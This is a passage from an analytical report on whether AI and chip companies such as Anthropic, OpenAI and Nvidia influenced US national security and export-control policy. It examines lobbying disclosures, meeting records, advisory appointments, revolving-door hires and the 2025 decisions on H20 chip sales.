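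For its defence issues, Anthropic reported contacts with both chambers of Congress, the White House Office, Commerce and the Treasury. Three months earlier it had reported only Congress and the White House. Anthropic may have contacted Commerce because of the June controls, but the report dates contacts only by quarter. Its lobbyists might have gone to Commerce in April to ask for tighter chip controls, or in June to ask for relief. The report also doesn't match agencies to issues, so it doesn't show which of the 18 issues they raised with the Treasury.

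Anthropic's disclosure doesn't list the Pentagon among the agencies contacted, even though the company lobbied on Pentagon procurement. Its lobbyists may have taken the matter to Congress and the White House instead. But companies list only the agencies that their registered lobbyists contacted. A meeting between the chief executive and the defence secretary would not put the Pentagon on the list, nor would talks with career officials or colonels, or technical discussions that an existing contract requires. The omission therefore doesn't rule out that Anthropic pressed the Pentagon that spring.

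### Why nobody can calculate the security share

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying that quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The report's total can be divided in several ways, each giving a different figure for spending on national security.

| Way of dividing the $1.97 million | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Defence is one of seven issue codes | 14% | $281,000 |
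| Five of the 25 issues mention export controls | 20% | $394,000 |
| Of 76 entries, counting repeats, 18 are under defence | 24% | $467,000 |
| Of the 25 issues, 18 appear under defence | 72% | $1,418,000 |

The highest of the four estimates is five times the lowest, and the true share could lie outside that range. All four are calculated as if Anthropic spent the same amount on every code, issue or entry, which is very unlikely. Its lobbyists could have spent most of the quarter on the Pentagon dispute and held a single meeting about health care. The 18 defence issues also include energy infrastructure and AI regulation in general, which many people would not call security policy.

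Even an exact share would not show what position the company took. Nvidia and its rival AMD also reported lobbying on export controls in early 2026, as Axios noted, and adding their spending to Anthropic's would combine money from opposing sides. A researcher has to look at a company's letters, testimony and public statements to learn its position.

### Spending by company

The table gives lobbying expenses in millions of dollars and includes Lockheed Martin as an example of a large defence contractor. A dash means the figure is missing, not zero.

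| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.97 | – |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.20 | – |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | 0.62 | 1.9 | – | 1.3 | 1.25 | – |
| Meta | – | – | 8.0 | – | 5.8 | – | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Lockheed Martin | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 4.18 | – |

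Anthropic's figures from 2024 to early 2026 come from LegiList, a site that republishes the filings. OpenAI's figures through the third quarter of 2025 come from the tracking site Ithildin, and subtracting them from Ithildin's total for 2023 to 2025 gives about $0.89 million for the final quarter. The 2025 figures for Nvidia and Meta come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), except Meta's first-quarter figure. That figure is inferred from Munis (2026), who reported in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that Meta spent about $900,000 less in early 2026 than a year before.

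Anthropic and OpenAI have quickly increased their lobbying spending, but they still spend little compared with large technology and defence companies. In the second quarter of 2026 they spent $3.17 million between them, less than Lockheed Martin alone and about half as much as Meta. The eight largest defence contractors together spent $19.68 million.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter total only $4.42 million. The $1.7 million difference is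 probably fees that outside firms reported, which the companies' own totals should already include. If the companies' combined total also grew by 23 per cent, it reached about $5.4 million in the third quarter.

The same problem seems to affect the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, which put Anthropic's spending from 2023 to 2025 at just over $5.1 million. Anthropic's own reports for 2024 and 2025 total $3.85 million, and the Examiner gave Anthropic's payments to three outside firms as nearly $1 million and roughly $250,000. These sums add up to $5.1 million, so the newspaper appears to have added the fees to a total that already included most of them. Only the $210,000 in fees for 2023 should be added, because Anthropic was not yet filing its own reports. The correct total would be about $4.06 million, a fifth less than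 the Examiner's figure.

### Totals for AI lobbying as a whole

The most widely quoted total for AI lobbying is almost $130 million in 2025, from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Bloomberg Government searched outside lobbying firms' filings for AI-related keywords and added up the income on every filing that matched. It counted the full income from each one, even if AI was one of many issues listed, because firms don't have to break down their income by issue.

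Suppose a client pays a firm $60,000 for three months of lobbying on tax, trade, energy, immigration, health care and AI. Bloomberg Government's method counts all $60,000 as AI lobbying, including the money spent on the other five issues. A tracker behind Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* splits each filing's amount evenly among its issues. It would assign $10,000 to AI, which is accurate only if the client spent the same on each issue.

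Bloomberg Government's keywords were also broad, including "robotics", "smart glasses", "big data" and "internet of things". But the reporters left out companies' reports on their own lobbying, so the salaries of Anthropic's or Meta's staff lobbyists are missing. Nobody knows whether the broad keywords inflated the $130 million figure more than this omission reduced it.

Not all of the money came from AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents music labels, reported paying outside lobbyists more than $1 million in filings that mentioned AI. A society that collects royalties for songwriters paid its lobbyists more than Anthropic paid its own outside firms. Both groups want stronger copyright protection against AI companies. The total therefore includes payments from groups with many different aims to lobbyists whose work touched on AI.

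Some of the growth may also come from relabeling existing work. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) quoted Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, in an earlier version of the same analysis. He said of anyone who had been lobbying on tech policy that "you've probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist". When a lobbyist who has worked for years on data privacy adds "artificial intelligence" to a filing, the whole fee counts toward the total, even if the lobbying has hardly changed.

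Relabelling would also inflate any yearly count of organisations that report AI lobbying. Such a count would have risen somewhat even if AI's share of lobbying had stayed the same, because lobbying on all subjects grew. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* shows 17,293 organisations with lobbyists in 2022, 17,674 in 2023, 18,027 in 2024 and 20,123 in 2025. The 2026 filings so far include 20,428, many of them the same organisations. Total spending rose from $4.25 billion in 2022 to $5.33 billion in 2025.

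*Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), by the campaign group Issue One, adds up all lobbying by a fixed list of 11 technology, social media and AI companies, which spent a combined $20 million in the first quarter of 2026. This method doesn't rely on keywords, but it includes lobbying on every subject, such as child safety, tax and privacy. Meta accounts for more than a third of the total, and Anthropic and OpenAI together account for about 13 per cent. The list also includes Snap and ByteDance, according to Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026).

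Issue One also counted 307 lobbyists at six of the companies, more than one for every two members of Congress. They may have worked on any subject, not necessarily national security. Issue One's spending figures can't be added to Bloomberg Government's because the totals that companies report already include the fees Bloomberg Government counts.

### What the reports leave out

Chief executives often do the most important lobbying themselves, and the disclosure reports include little information about it. If an executive flies to Washington to discuss a contract with a senior defence official, the company must include the flight and a share of the executive's salary in its total. But it doesn't have to list the meeting, or name an executive who spends less than 20 per cent of their time on lobbying. A dinner with the president might add only a few thousand dollars to the total but could affect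 policy more than all the other lobbying in the report.

Companies also pay for advice that the Act doesn't cover. The lobbying firm Forbes Tate helps TurbineOne, a defence AI company, with its messaging on AI. Bloomberg Government pointed out that neither company has to disclose the fees, because Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne.

Research counts as lobbying only if the people preparing it intend it, at the time, for use in lobbying contacts. A company need not disclose a general grant to a think tank, even if officials later rely on the think tank's work. A company using the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definitions also does not have to include the cost of advertisements urging voters to contact Congress.

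Disclosures only partly show the lobbying that AI companies do through trade associations. A member company's reported total includes the share of its dues spent on lobbying but doesn't list it separately. The association files its own report, which doesn't show what each member wanted. For example, the Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, but its report doesn't break down how much of that served any one AI company.

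Election spending is also separate from lobbying, and much larger. Major AI companies and their executives had put almost $200 million into super PACs for the 2026 midterms by April, according to Issue One. Super PACs are political committees that can raise unlimited sums but can't give to candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, New York Post). That is 11 times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of the year.

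### Why did spending rise?

The rise in spending could mean that AI companies are gaining influence, catching up from almost nothing, defending themselves against hostile policies, or simply getting bigger. Spending would rise under all four explanations, so the rise alone does little to distinguish them. The explanations differ on when spending should have risen and at which companies.

Much of the growth in AI companies' lobbying since 2023 reflects newer companies catching up with established ones. OpenAI first lobbied Congress in the last quarter of 2023, when it had one in-house lobbyist, according to Bloomberg Law. When spending starts this low, small increases produce large percentages. Anthropic's spending rose 333 per cent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, but the increase was $1.2 million, only slightly more than Meta cut from its own spending over the same period. Spending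 by established companies mostly did not rise. Google and Microsoft spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarised a Financial Times report. Lobbyists and policy experts told the Financial Times that the AI companies were building a more permanent presence in Washington.

The companies' growth would be enough to explain the size of the increase in lobbying. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At an annual rate, its computing spending grew about 92-fold, while its lobbying spending grew about 38-fold, from $210,000 in 2023 to an annual rate of $7.9 million in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's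 lobbying spending therefore fell by more than half relative to its computing spending.

Neither explanation accounts well for sudden jumps. Nvidia's lobbying spending tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025, much faster than a large company grows. Anthropic's spending fell at the end of 2025 and then nearly doubled in early 2026, when it was fighting the Pentagon. One of Anthropic's hires is also hard to explain except as self-defence. Days after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, the company hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong ties to the Trump administration, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Ben's Bites.

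But some of the expansion began before that. Three other lobbying firms registered to work for Anthropic between November 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI, which had no comparable fight with the Pentagon, also increased its spending by $460,000, or 82 per cent, in the year to early 2026. If Anthropic's spending would otherwise have grown by the same amount, its disputes would account for the remaining $740,000 of its $1.2 million increase. This is a rough guess, because the companies differ in many other ways.

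Companies may lobby to protect their interests even when they are not responding to a particular government action against them. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said in an article reposted by Mehlman Consulting that a year earlier companies "were lobbying on AI in the abstract", and that they now faced real government action. Hoefer sells lobbying services, so he has an interest in saying this, but the timing is consistent with his account. If he is right, government policy was driving the companies' lobbying, whereas people usually infer from a rise in spending that lobbying is driving policy.

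The disclosures give the least support to the idea that higher spending means growing influence. They don't record outcomes, and research on other industries found that spending is a weak guide to who wins. The Washington Examiner nevertheless credited Anthropic's expensive lobbyists with part of its legislative success, chiefly the Senate's decision in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI laws. Google and OpenAI had lobbied for the ban. Anthropic spent $0.92 million on all its lobbying in the quarter before the decision, while Google spends around $3 million in a typical quarter, so the ban should have passed if money decided the matter. Republican senators had their own objections to the ban, and the disclosures don't show whether Anthropic's lobbyists changed any of their minds.

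Anthropic's record spending in the second quarter of 2026 also did not prevent Commerce from imposing controls on the company in June. The lobbying may still have had an effect, since without it the controls might have come sooner or lasted longer.

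## Who meets whom, and what can records of access prove?

Meeting records fill some gaps in lobbying disclosures because they can show which executive met which official and when. They rarely give much detail about what the two discussed. Governments differ greatly in what they publish, and the records that matter most for American national security policy are among the hardest to get.

### White House visitor logs

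The Secret Service logs the visitors it clears to enter the White House complex, but public access to the logs has varied between presidents.

| Administration | Visitor logs |
|---|---|
| Clinton | The presidential library later released logs for 1996 to 2001 in response to information requests |
| George W. Bush | The library has released only a handful of entries, according to Miller |
| Obama | The White House published about 5.9 million entries from September 2009 |
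| Trump, first term | The White House stopped publication in April 2017, but the public can request the records since January 2026 |
| Biden | The White House published logs monthly |
| Trump, second term | The White House does not publish them |

*The President Will See Whom Now?* (Miller, 2022) used the Clinton and Obama White House logs to study which interest groups presidents meet, and its *Supplemental Information* described the history of the earlier records. The first Trump administration cited national security and privacy when it stopped publishing the logs, according to the National Security Archive (2017), a research organisation that sued for them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump White House will not release visitor logs* (2025) confirmed that the second Trump administration would not publish them either.

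The law keeps these records closed until five years after a president leaves office. The public could request records from Trump's first term starting on 20 January 2026 (American Oversight, 2026), and Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, has asked for the visitor logs and the president's daily diaries. If Trump leaves office in January 2029, the logs from his second term will stay closed until 2034. No published log therefore covers Jensen Huang's meetings with Trump or the White House lunch for AI executives on 29 September 2026.

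Even the published logs are incomplete. Obama's lawyers deleted some names for national security and other reasons, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *White House Decides Against Releasing Visitor Records*. News reports in 2010 alleged that his staff met lobbyists just outside the White House complex to keep the meetings out of the logs, but the White House denied this. The National Security Archive (2021) learned from its lawsuit that the Secret Service had orders in Trump's first term not to keep records of visitors to his own properties, where he often did official business.

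The logs also contain little information about the subject of a meeting. Elon Musk visited Biden's West Wing on 13 September 2023, and the log of his visit appeared in late December. The public knows that he discussed AI with technology aides only because an official told reporters, according to Fortune (2024).

Miller's work gives some reason to trust the logs as a rough guide. He matched the names of registered lobbyists to visitors in Obama's logs, then compared the results with a survey of lobbyists. Of 406 organisations, only 20 reported White House meetings that his data had missed. Organisations that often met officials inside the complex also tended to meet them elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.77 under Obama and 0.62 under Trump. A researcher with good logs could therefore reasonably guess which organisations had access overall, though not who attended a particular private dinner.

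Simple counts of visits are harder to interpret. Tech Transparency Project's *Google's White House Meetings* counted 427 visits by employees of Google and associated companies between January 2009 and October 2015. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, found that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had visited Biden's White House dozens of times while his company was trying to influence AI policy. But Microsoft also sells software to the government and has long worked with it on cybersecurity, so some of those visits may have had nothing to do with AI.

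### British and European records

British departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' outside meetings, with the date, organisation and purpose of each. The stated purpose can be very vague. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's list for July to September 2025 describes a meeting with Anthropic on 30 July as "Meeting to discuss AI" (DSIT, 2025). An entry for 24 July doesn't name the organisation.

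Information requests sometimes reveal what was discussed in meetings. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) used one to obtain redacted documents about Anthropic's meetings with Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. They show that Anthropic had requested a meeting with Kyle and the prime minister, and that the discussions covered energy and future AI summits. In one meeting, Kyle explained why the government had decided to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That part of the conversation, at least, can't have caused the decision, because the government had already made it.

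Officials can refuse such requests or answer only in part. The department released some of the briefings and notes from ministers' 2024 meetings with technology companies, according to DSIT's *Response* (2025). Eastern Eye reported that when the Guardian asked for all the outside meetings of Varun Chandra, the prime minister's business adviser, the Cabinet Office called the request "vexatious". Two researchers spent more than a year asking seven European governments for records of contacts with Big Tech about AI, and received minimal disclosures, vague justifications and some outright refusals, according to the Good Lobby, a campaign group.

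The European Commission now has the most informative rules. Its *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) requires managers from head of unit upwards to publish information on every meeting with an interest representative within two weeks. Where the rules of the EU's transparency register apply, these managers may meet only registered organisations. Since January 2025 they have also had to publish minutes with the main points and positions from each meeting. A researcher can therefore check whether a company asked for something before the Commission proposed it, which neither American visitor logs nor British meeting lists normally allow.

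The Decision exempts spontaneous and purely social meetings. It also exempts meetings in which an organisation answers a direct and specific Commission request for facts, data or expertise. The public record could therefore omit a meeting in which officials asked an AI company how its models work, even if the answer changed a rule.

The new rules make it hard to compare access over time. They raised the number of officials who must publish their meetings from about 400 to 1,500, according to The Good Lobby. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* counted 27,523 meetings since the current Commission took office in December 2024, more than in the previous five-year term. Much of that increase must come from wider reporting, so we can't conclude that lobbyists' access grew as much.

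### How AI companies' access compares with that of other groups

Kyle held 15 meetings with seven American companies (Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia) in the first quarter of 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter, according to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025). But DSIT's official list (2025) shows that at least three of the 15, with Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, were part of a series about the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Kyle held those three meetings on 6 and 7 January, about a week before the government published the plan. Without them, the increase would have been from ten to 12.

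Group meetings make access harder to measure. In May 2025, according to DSIT, Kyle held a roundtable on AI and jobs with 11 organisations, including Google DeepMind, the Trades Union Congress (the federation of British unions) and several research institutes. In a simple tally, each organisation would have one meeting, the same as a company whose chief executive had an hour alone with the minister.

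Published analyses from Brussels allow a better comparison between companies and other groups. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, analyses meetings about the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The table compares its figures with three baselines that are not specific to AI, from The Good Lobby (2026), Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* and Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025). A dash marks a missing figure.

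| Meetings | Business | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials, on AI, 2023 | 87% | 12% |
| Members of the European Parliament, on AI, 2023 | 67% | about 10% |
| 13 commissioners involved in simplifying EU rules, 2025 | 84% | 7.8% |
| Present Commission, all subjects | – | 16% |
| UK business department, 2023 to mid-2024 | 92% | – |

The first row covers 97 meetings: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later gave a lower share for industry, 78 per cent, perhaps because the first count stopped before the end of the year. The British row counts the people and organisations at meetings rather than the meetings themselves. It also covers a business department, which has an obvious reason to meet businesses.

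Business clearly gets most of the access, but its share looks much the same on AI as on other subjects, so the figures are weak evidence that AI companies have unusual access. They also don't show whether officials favour business, because companies may ask for more meetings. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many of each group's requests officials refused. The European figures also concern regulation of AI products, and the AI Act exempts military and national security uses.

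### Advisory seats

Some executives get regular access through a standing role. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Its members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, along with academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. The board lasted less than nine months. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* dates the memo ending all DHS advisory committee memberships to 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. Kowatek's *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs* lists the AI board among those affected.

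In March 2026, Trump appointed Huang and Su to another body, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The 13 appointees listed in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors on Science* (2026) also include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Amodei was not appointed. Neither were Altman and Musk, as *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) points out. Only one of the 13 was a university scientist, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) described as an apparent departure from the councils of Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. The White House said it would appoint more members.

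Huang and Su had seats under both presidents, while Altman and Amodei lost theirs. A researcher could check whether policy then moved towards the chip makers and away from the model developers, but such a shift would not by itself show that the seats gave companies influence, because Trump chose his own advisers. If he preferred companies whose aims he already shared, those companies would do better than the others even if the council never met.

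The Army has gone further and made executives part-time officers. On 13 June 2025 it swore in four as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew of Thinking Machines Lab, a young AI company. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) describes them as senior advisers who would bring private-sector expertise to the Army's technology projects. The Army commissioned a second group on 10 June 2026, after Weil had left his post at OpenAI (U.S. Army, 2026). Advice these officers give while serving does not appear in their companies' lobbying disclosures.

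Three days after the first ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon must have been preparing the contract for much longer than three days, so the dates alone don't show that it resulted from Weil's commission. The commission and the contract may both have come from the same wish to bring commercial AI into the armed forces.

### Moves between government and AI companies

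Michael Kratsios, who co-chairs Trump's science council, worked on technology policy in the first Trump White House before joining Scale AI in 2021. He returned to the White House in 2025 from Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, so people often cite him as an example of industry moving into government. But if his views now match the company's, he may have held them before it hired him. His speeches and decisions from 2017 to early 2021 are the natural baseline for judging whether working there changed his views.

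Tarun Chhabra moved in the other direction, from government to an AI company. He worked at the National Security Council from 2021 to 2025, where he led the development of American policy on export controls, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He is now head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). If Anthropic's proposals resemble the Biden administration's chip controls, Chhabra may have brought the government's thinking to the company, so the resemblance would not be evidence that Anthropic influenced the Biden policy. He may still help Anthropic influence later policy, because he knows how officials draft these rules and what arguments they find convincing.

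The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) identified more than 100 former senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir. The project campaigns against such moves. Its tracker covers only one administration and doesn't compare these companies with universities, banks or law firms, which also regularly hire former officials.

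Former Biden officials are odd hires for a company that mainly wants access to Trump. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in less revenue after that senator left office, which suggests that connections to people out of power are worth less. The companies may want the officials' expertise or, as the Revolving Door Project fears, may be preparing for the next Democratic administration. In the second case, any effect on policy would come years after the hire.

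### Testing whether a meeting mattered

The simplest test compares policy before and after a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory applied this test to the AI Act. In March 2023, the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the act proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Members reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month that year. By June, the Parliament had settled on lighter obligations for the general-purpose models behind such systems, and the Observatory concluded that lobbying appeared to have succeeded.

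That may be right, but the proposal had triggered much of the lobbying, and it also drew objections from other politicians. Axel Voss, a conservative member, said it would classify many harmless activities as high-risk. The companies' arguments and the politicians' objections came at about the same time, so the change in the text can't show which mattered. A better test would start with members who held similar views in February and compare the later positions of those who met the companies and those who didn't.

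Such comparisons work only if policy does not determine who gets a meeting. The experiment on donors and congressional offices randomised what the offices knew about their visitors, but officials usually choose whom to see. Miller found that presidents largely control White House meetings and favour well-resourced groups that share their views. He surveyed lobbyists whose clients had had no White House meetings and asked whether the White House had turned down a request. Only 9 of 151 said yes for Obama and 15 of 252 for Trump, so he inferred that few had asked. The response rate was only about 10 per cent, but the results are consistent with the White House choosing whom it wants to meet and inviting them.

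An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose an agency lets exporters ship up to 1,000 AI chips to a foreign buyer without a licence. On 1 March, after reading an intelligence report, officials draft a rule that cuts the limit to 400. On 10 March they call in a model developer, which has never raised the subject with them, to check whether 400 chips would be enough to train a dangerous model. The developer welcomes the cut and suggests 300. On 1 April the agency publishes a limit of 350.

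The draft shows that officials had already decided before the meeting to cut the limit from 1,000 to 400. The limit after the meeting was 350, so if they would otherwise have kept to 400, the meeting accounts for at most 50 of the 650 cut, or 8 per cent. A researcher who sees only the public record will find just the limits before and after the meeting, and may credit the developer with the whole cut.

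Comparing companies would not fix the problem. Suppose a chip maker wanted to keep the limit at 1,000 and got no meeting. The company with access got nearly everything it wanted and the chip maker got nothing, but the agency had chosen its direction before it decided whom to invite.

Kyle's meetings in January 2025 show signs of this reverse pattern. He met Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft on one day and Google the next. The official list gives the same purpose for all four, which suggests that the department arranged the meetings around its plan. The plan was almost finished by then, so the meetings are poor evidence that the companies shaped it, though the companies could have done so in the months before.

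To detect the reverse pattern, in which policy leads to meetings, a researcher needs to know who asked for the meeting, when officials began work on the decision and what their draft contained at the time. A placebo comparison, which applies the same measure where influence is impossible or unlikely, also helps. For example, if policy usually moves as far towards a company in the month before a meeting as in the month after, the meetings are probably following the policy. Visits timed for reasons unrelated to the policy are better evidence. Musk was already in Washington for a summit at the Capitol on the day he visited the White House in 2023, so the timing of his visit may have had little to do with any White House decision.

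### When officials need what companies know

Officials defend these meetings by saying they can't make good AI policy without talking to the people who build AI. Kyle told a Google conference that he would not apologise for meeting technology companies because "that is the job". He accepted the Guardian's count of 28 meetings in six months and described it as about two a week, though it is closer to one. The Army gave a similar reason for commissioning executives. Companies do know things that officials can't easily learn elsewhere, such as what an unreleased model can do or who is trying to copy it.

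This is a good defence of holding them, but it does not show that the meetings have no influence. A company that changes a policy by telling officials something true has still influenced it, even if that is not capture.

Critics reply that relying on companies' knowledge itself gives them influence, because they can choose which facts to share and which risks to emphasise. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) argues that technology companies used an industry-dominated expert group to influence the early drafting of the AI Act. The British government invited Google's AI chief to "sense check" its new AI policy a few weeks after the 2024 election, according to documents obtained by Democracy for Sale. Someone asked to check a policy can influence it by correcting errors or by calling a proposal they dislike technically impossible.

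Access matters less when officials can check what companies tell them. A government with its own researchers can test a company's claims about its models, and rival companies have reasons to expose each other's exaggerations about export controls. Rivals have less reason to do this when their interests align, as they do on the value of AI to the armed forces. If officials also heard a company's technical point from a university or government laboratory, they would probably have reached the same policy without the company.

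## Did Nvidia's lobbying change American chip export policy?

Nvidia's campaign to sell AI chips abroad is the fullest available test of whether a company changed national security policy. American policy changed direction several times in two years, so researchers can compare several decisions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about some of them under oath in December 2026. Huang probably influenced the price Nvidia paid for permission to sell chips to China. He may also have influenced the decision to allow the sales, but he failed to stop two important restrictions.

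The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia has generally wanted looser limits and Anthropic tighter ones. The table shows which company's general position each later decision matched.

| Date | Decision | Company it suited |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration limits AI chip exports worldwide | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks sales of the H20 chip to China | Anthropic |
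| May 2025 | The Trump administration withdraws the worldwide limits | Nvidia |
| July–August 2025 | The Trump administration allows H20 sales, for 15% of the revenue | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25% payment | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves new chip limits out of the defence bill | Nvidia |
| November 2026 | The Trump administration restricts remote access to chips | Anthropic |

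### The January 2025 rule and its withdrawal

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which left chip exports to 18 close allies almost unrestricted, capped exports to most other countries, and kept the existing restrictions on China. One aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries.

Nvidia called the rule misguided on the day it came out. Anthropic supported it, and in April 2025 asked the Commerce Department to reduce the number of chips buyers in the capped countries could import without a licence. Anthropic also described smugglers hiding chips in prosthetic baby bumps and among live lobsters, which Nvidia dismissed as tall tales. In December 2026 Huang told senators he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News's *An Edit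 of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026).

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Nvidia's claim to have influenced this decision passes a simple hoop test, because it had objected to the rule four months earlier. But Microsoft, Oracle and governments of countries facing caps had also objected. Trump was also undoing many of Biden's technology policies, and on the day of the announcement he was in Saudi Arabia, which faced a cap and wanted to buy large numbers of chips. The administration would probably have withdrawn the rule even if Nvidia had kept quiet, because most of the pressure against it would have remained.

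### The dinner at Mar-a-Lago

On Friday 4 April 2025, Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The following Wednesday, NPR's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that the White House had paused planned limits on the H20, the most powerful AI chip that American companies could legally sell to China. Two unnamed sources said officials had worked on the limits for months and had been ready to impose them that week. One said the White House changed course after Nvidia promised new investment in American data centres.

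The policy did not last, which makes this a weaker example of influence. On 9 April, the day NPR published its report, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both notices in a securities filing the next day and said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 stock and commitments.

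Either NPR's sources were wrong about the pause or it lasted only a few days. A researcher would have counted the case as a success for Nvidia on 10 April and as a clear failure a week later. Reports that officials have shelved a plan describe an intention, which the officials can reverse without telling anyone. It is safer to record a decision only once it has legal effect, and then to check how long it lasted.

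Feng and Allyn's article was more cautious than its headline. They did not know whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner, and they gave another possible reason for the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, had lost many senior staff, including its top export control expert, so it could have missed a deadline without any lobbying.

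The evidence that the government made its own decision is strongest for the April restriction. Officials had been preparing it for months. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had called for it in February, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that alarmed policymakers. The government then imposed it even though Nvidia had just paid for access and promised investment. Anthropic asked the White House in March to restrict the H20, probably after the planning had begun. Its request might have encouraged officials, but it probably did not give them the idea.

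Officials may also have had motives other than security. Feng and Allyn's sources had assumed that the H20 would become part of Trump's trade war with China. If they were right, officials may have imposed the restriction partly to gain leverage, which would still be the government's own aim.

### The July reversal

Three months later the administration allowed H20 sales again. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) draws on American news reports to describe Huang's campaign before the decision. Huang argued that the ban would push other countries towards Chinese chips and weaken American leadership in AI. He gained the support of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and then met Trump in the Oval Office. The administration reversed its policy within days, and unnamed insiders credited Huang.

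Huang told reporters in Beijing that week that he did not think he had changed the president's mind. This is weak evidence, because a chief executive who needs the president's goodwill has good reason to let him take the credit. The insiders' accounts are also weak evidence, because the insiders may have only inferred what happened from the same sequence of events that everyone else saw.

Feng and Allyn's report shows that the Mar-a-Lago dinner came before the April ban, although Mukherjee lists it among Huang's responses to the ban. The dinner therefore did not prevent the ban, whereas Mukherjee's order would make it look like a step towards getting the ban lifted.

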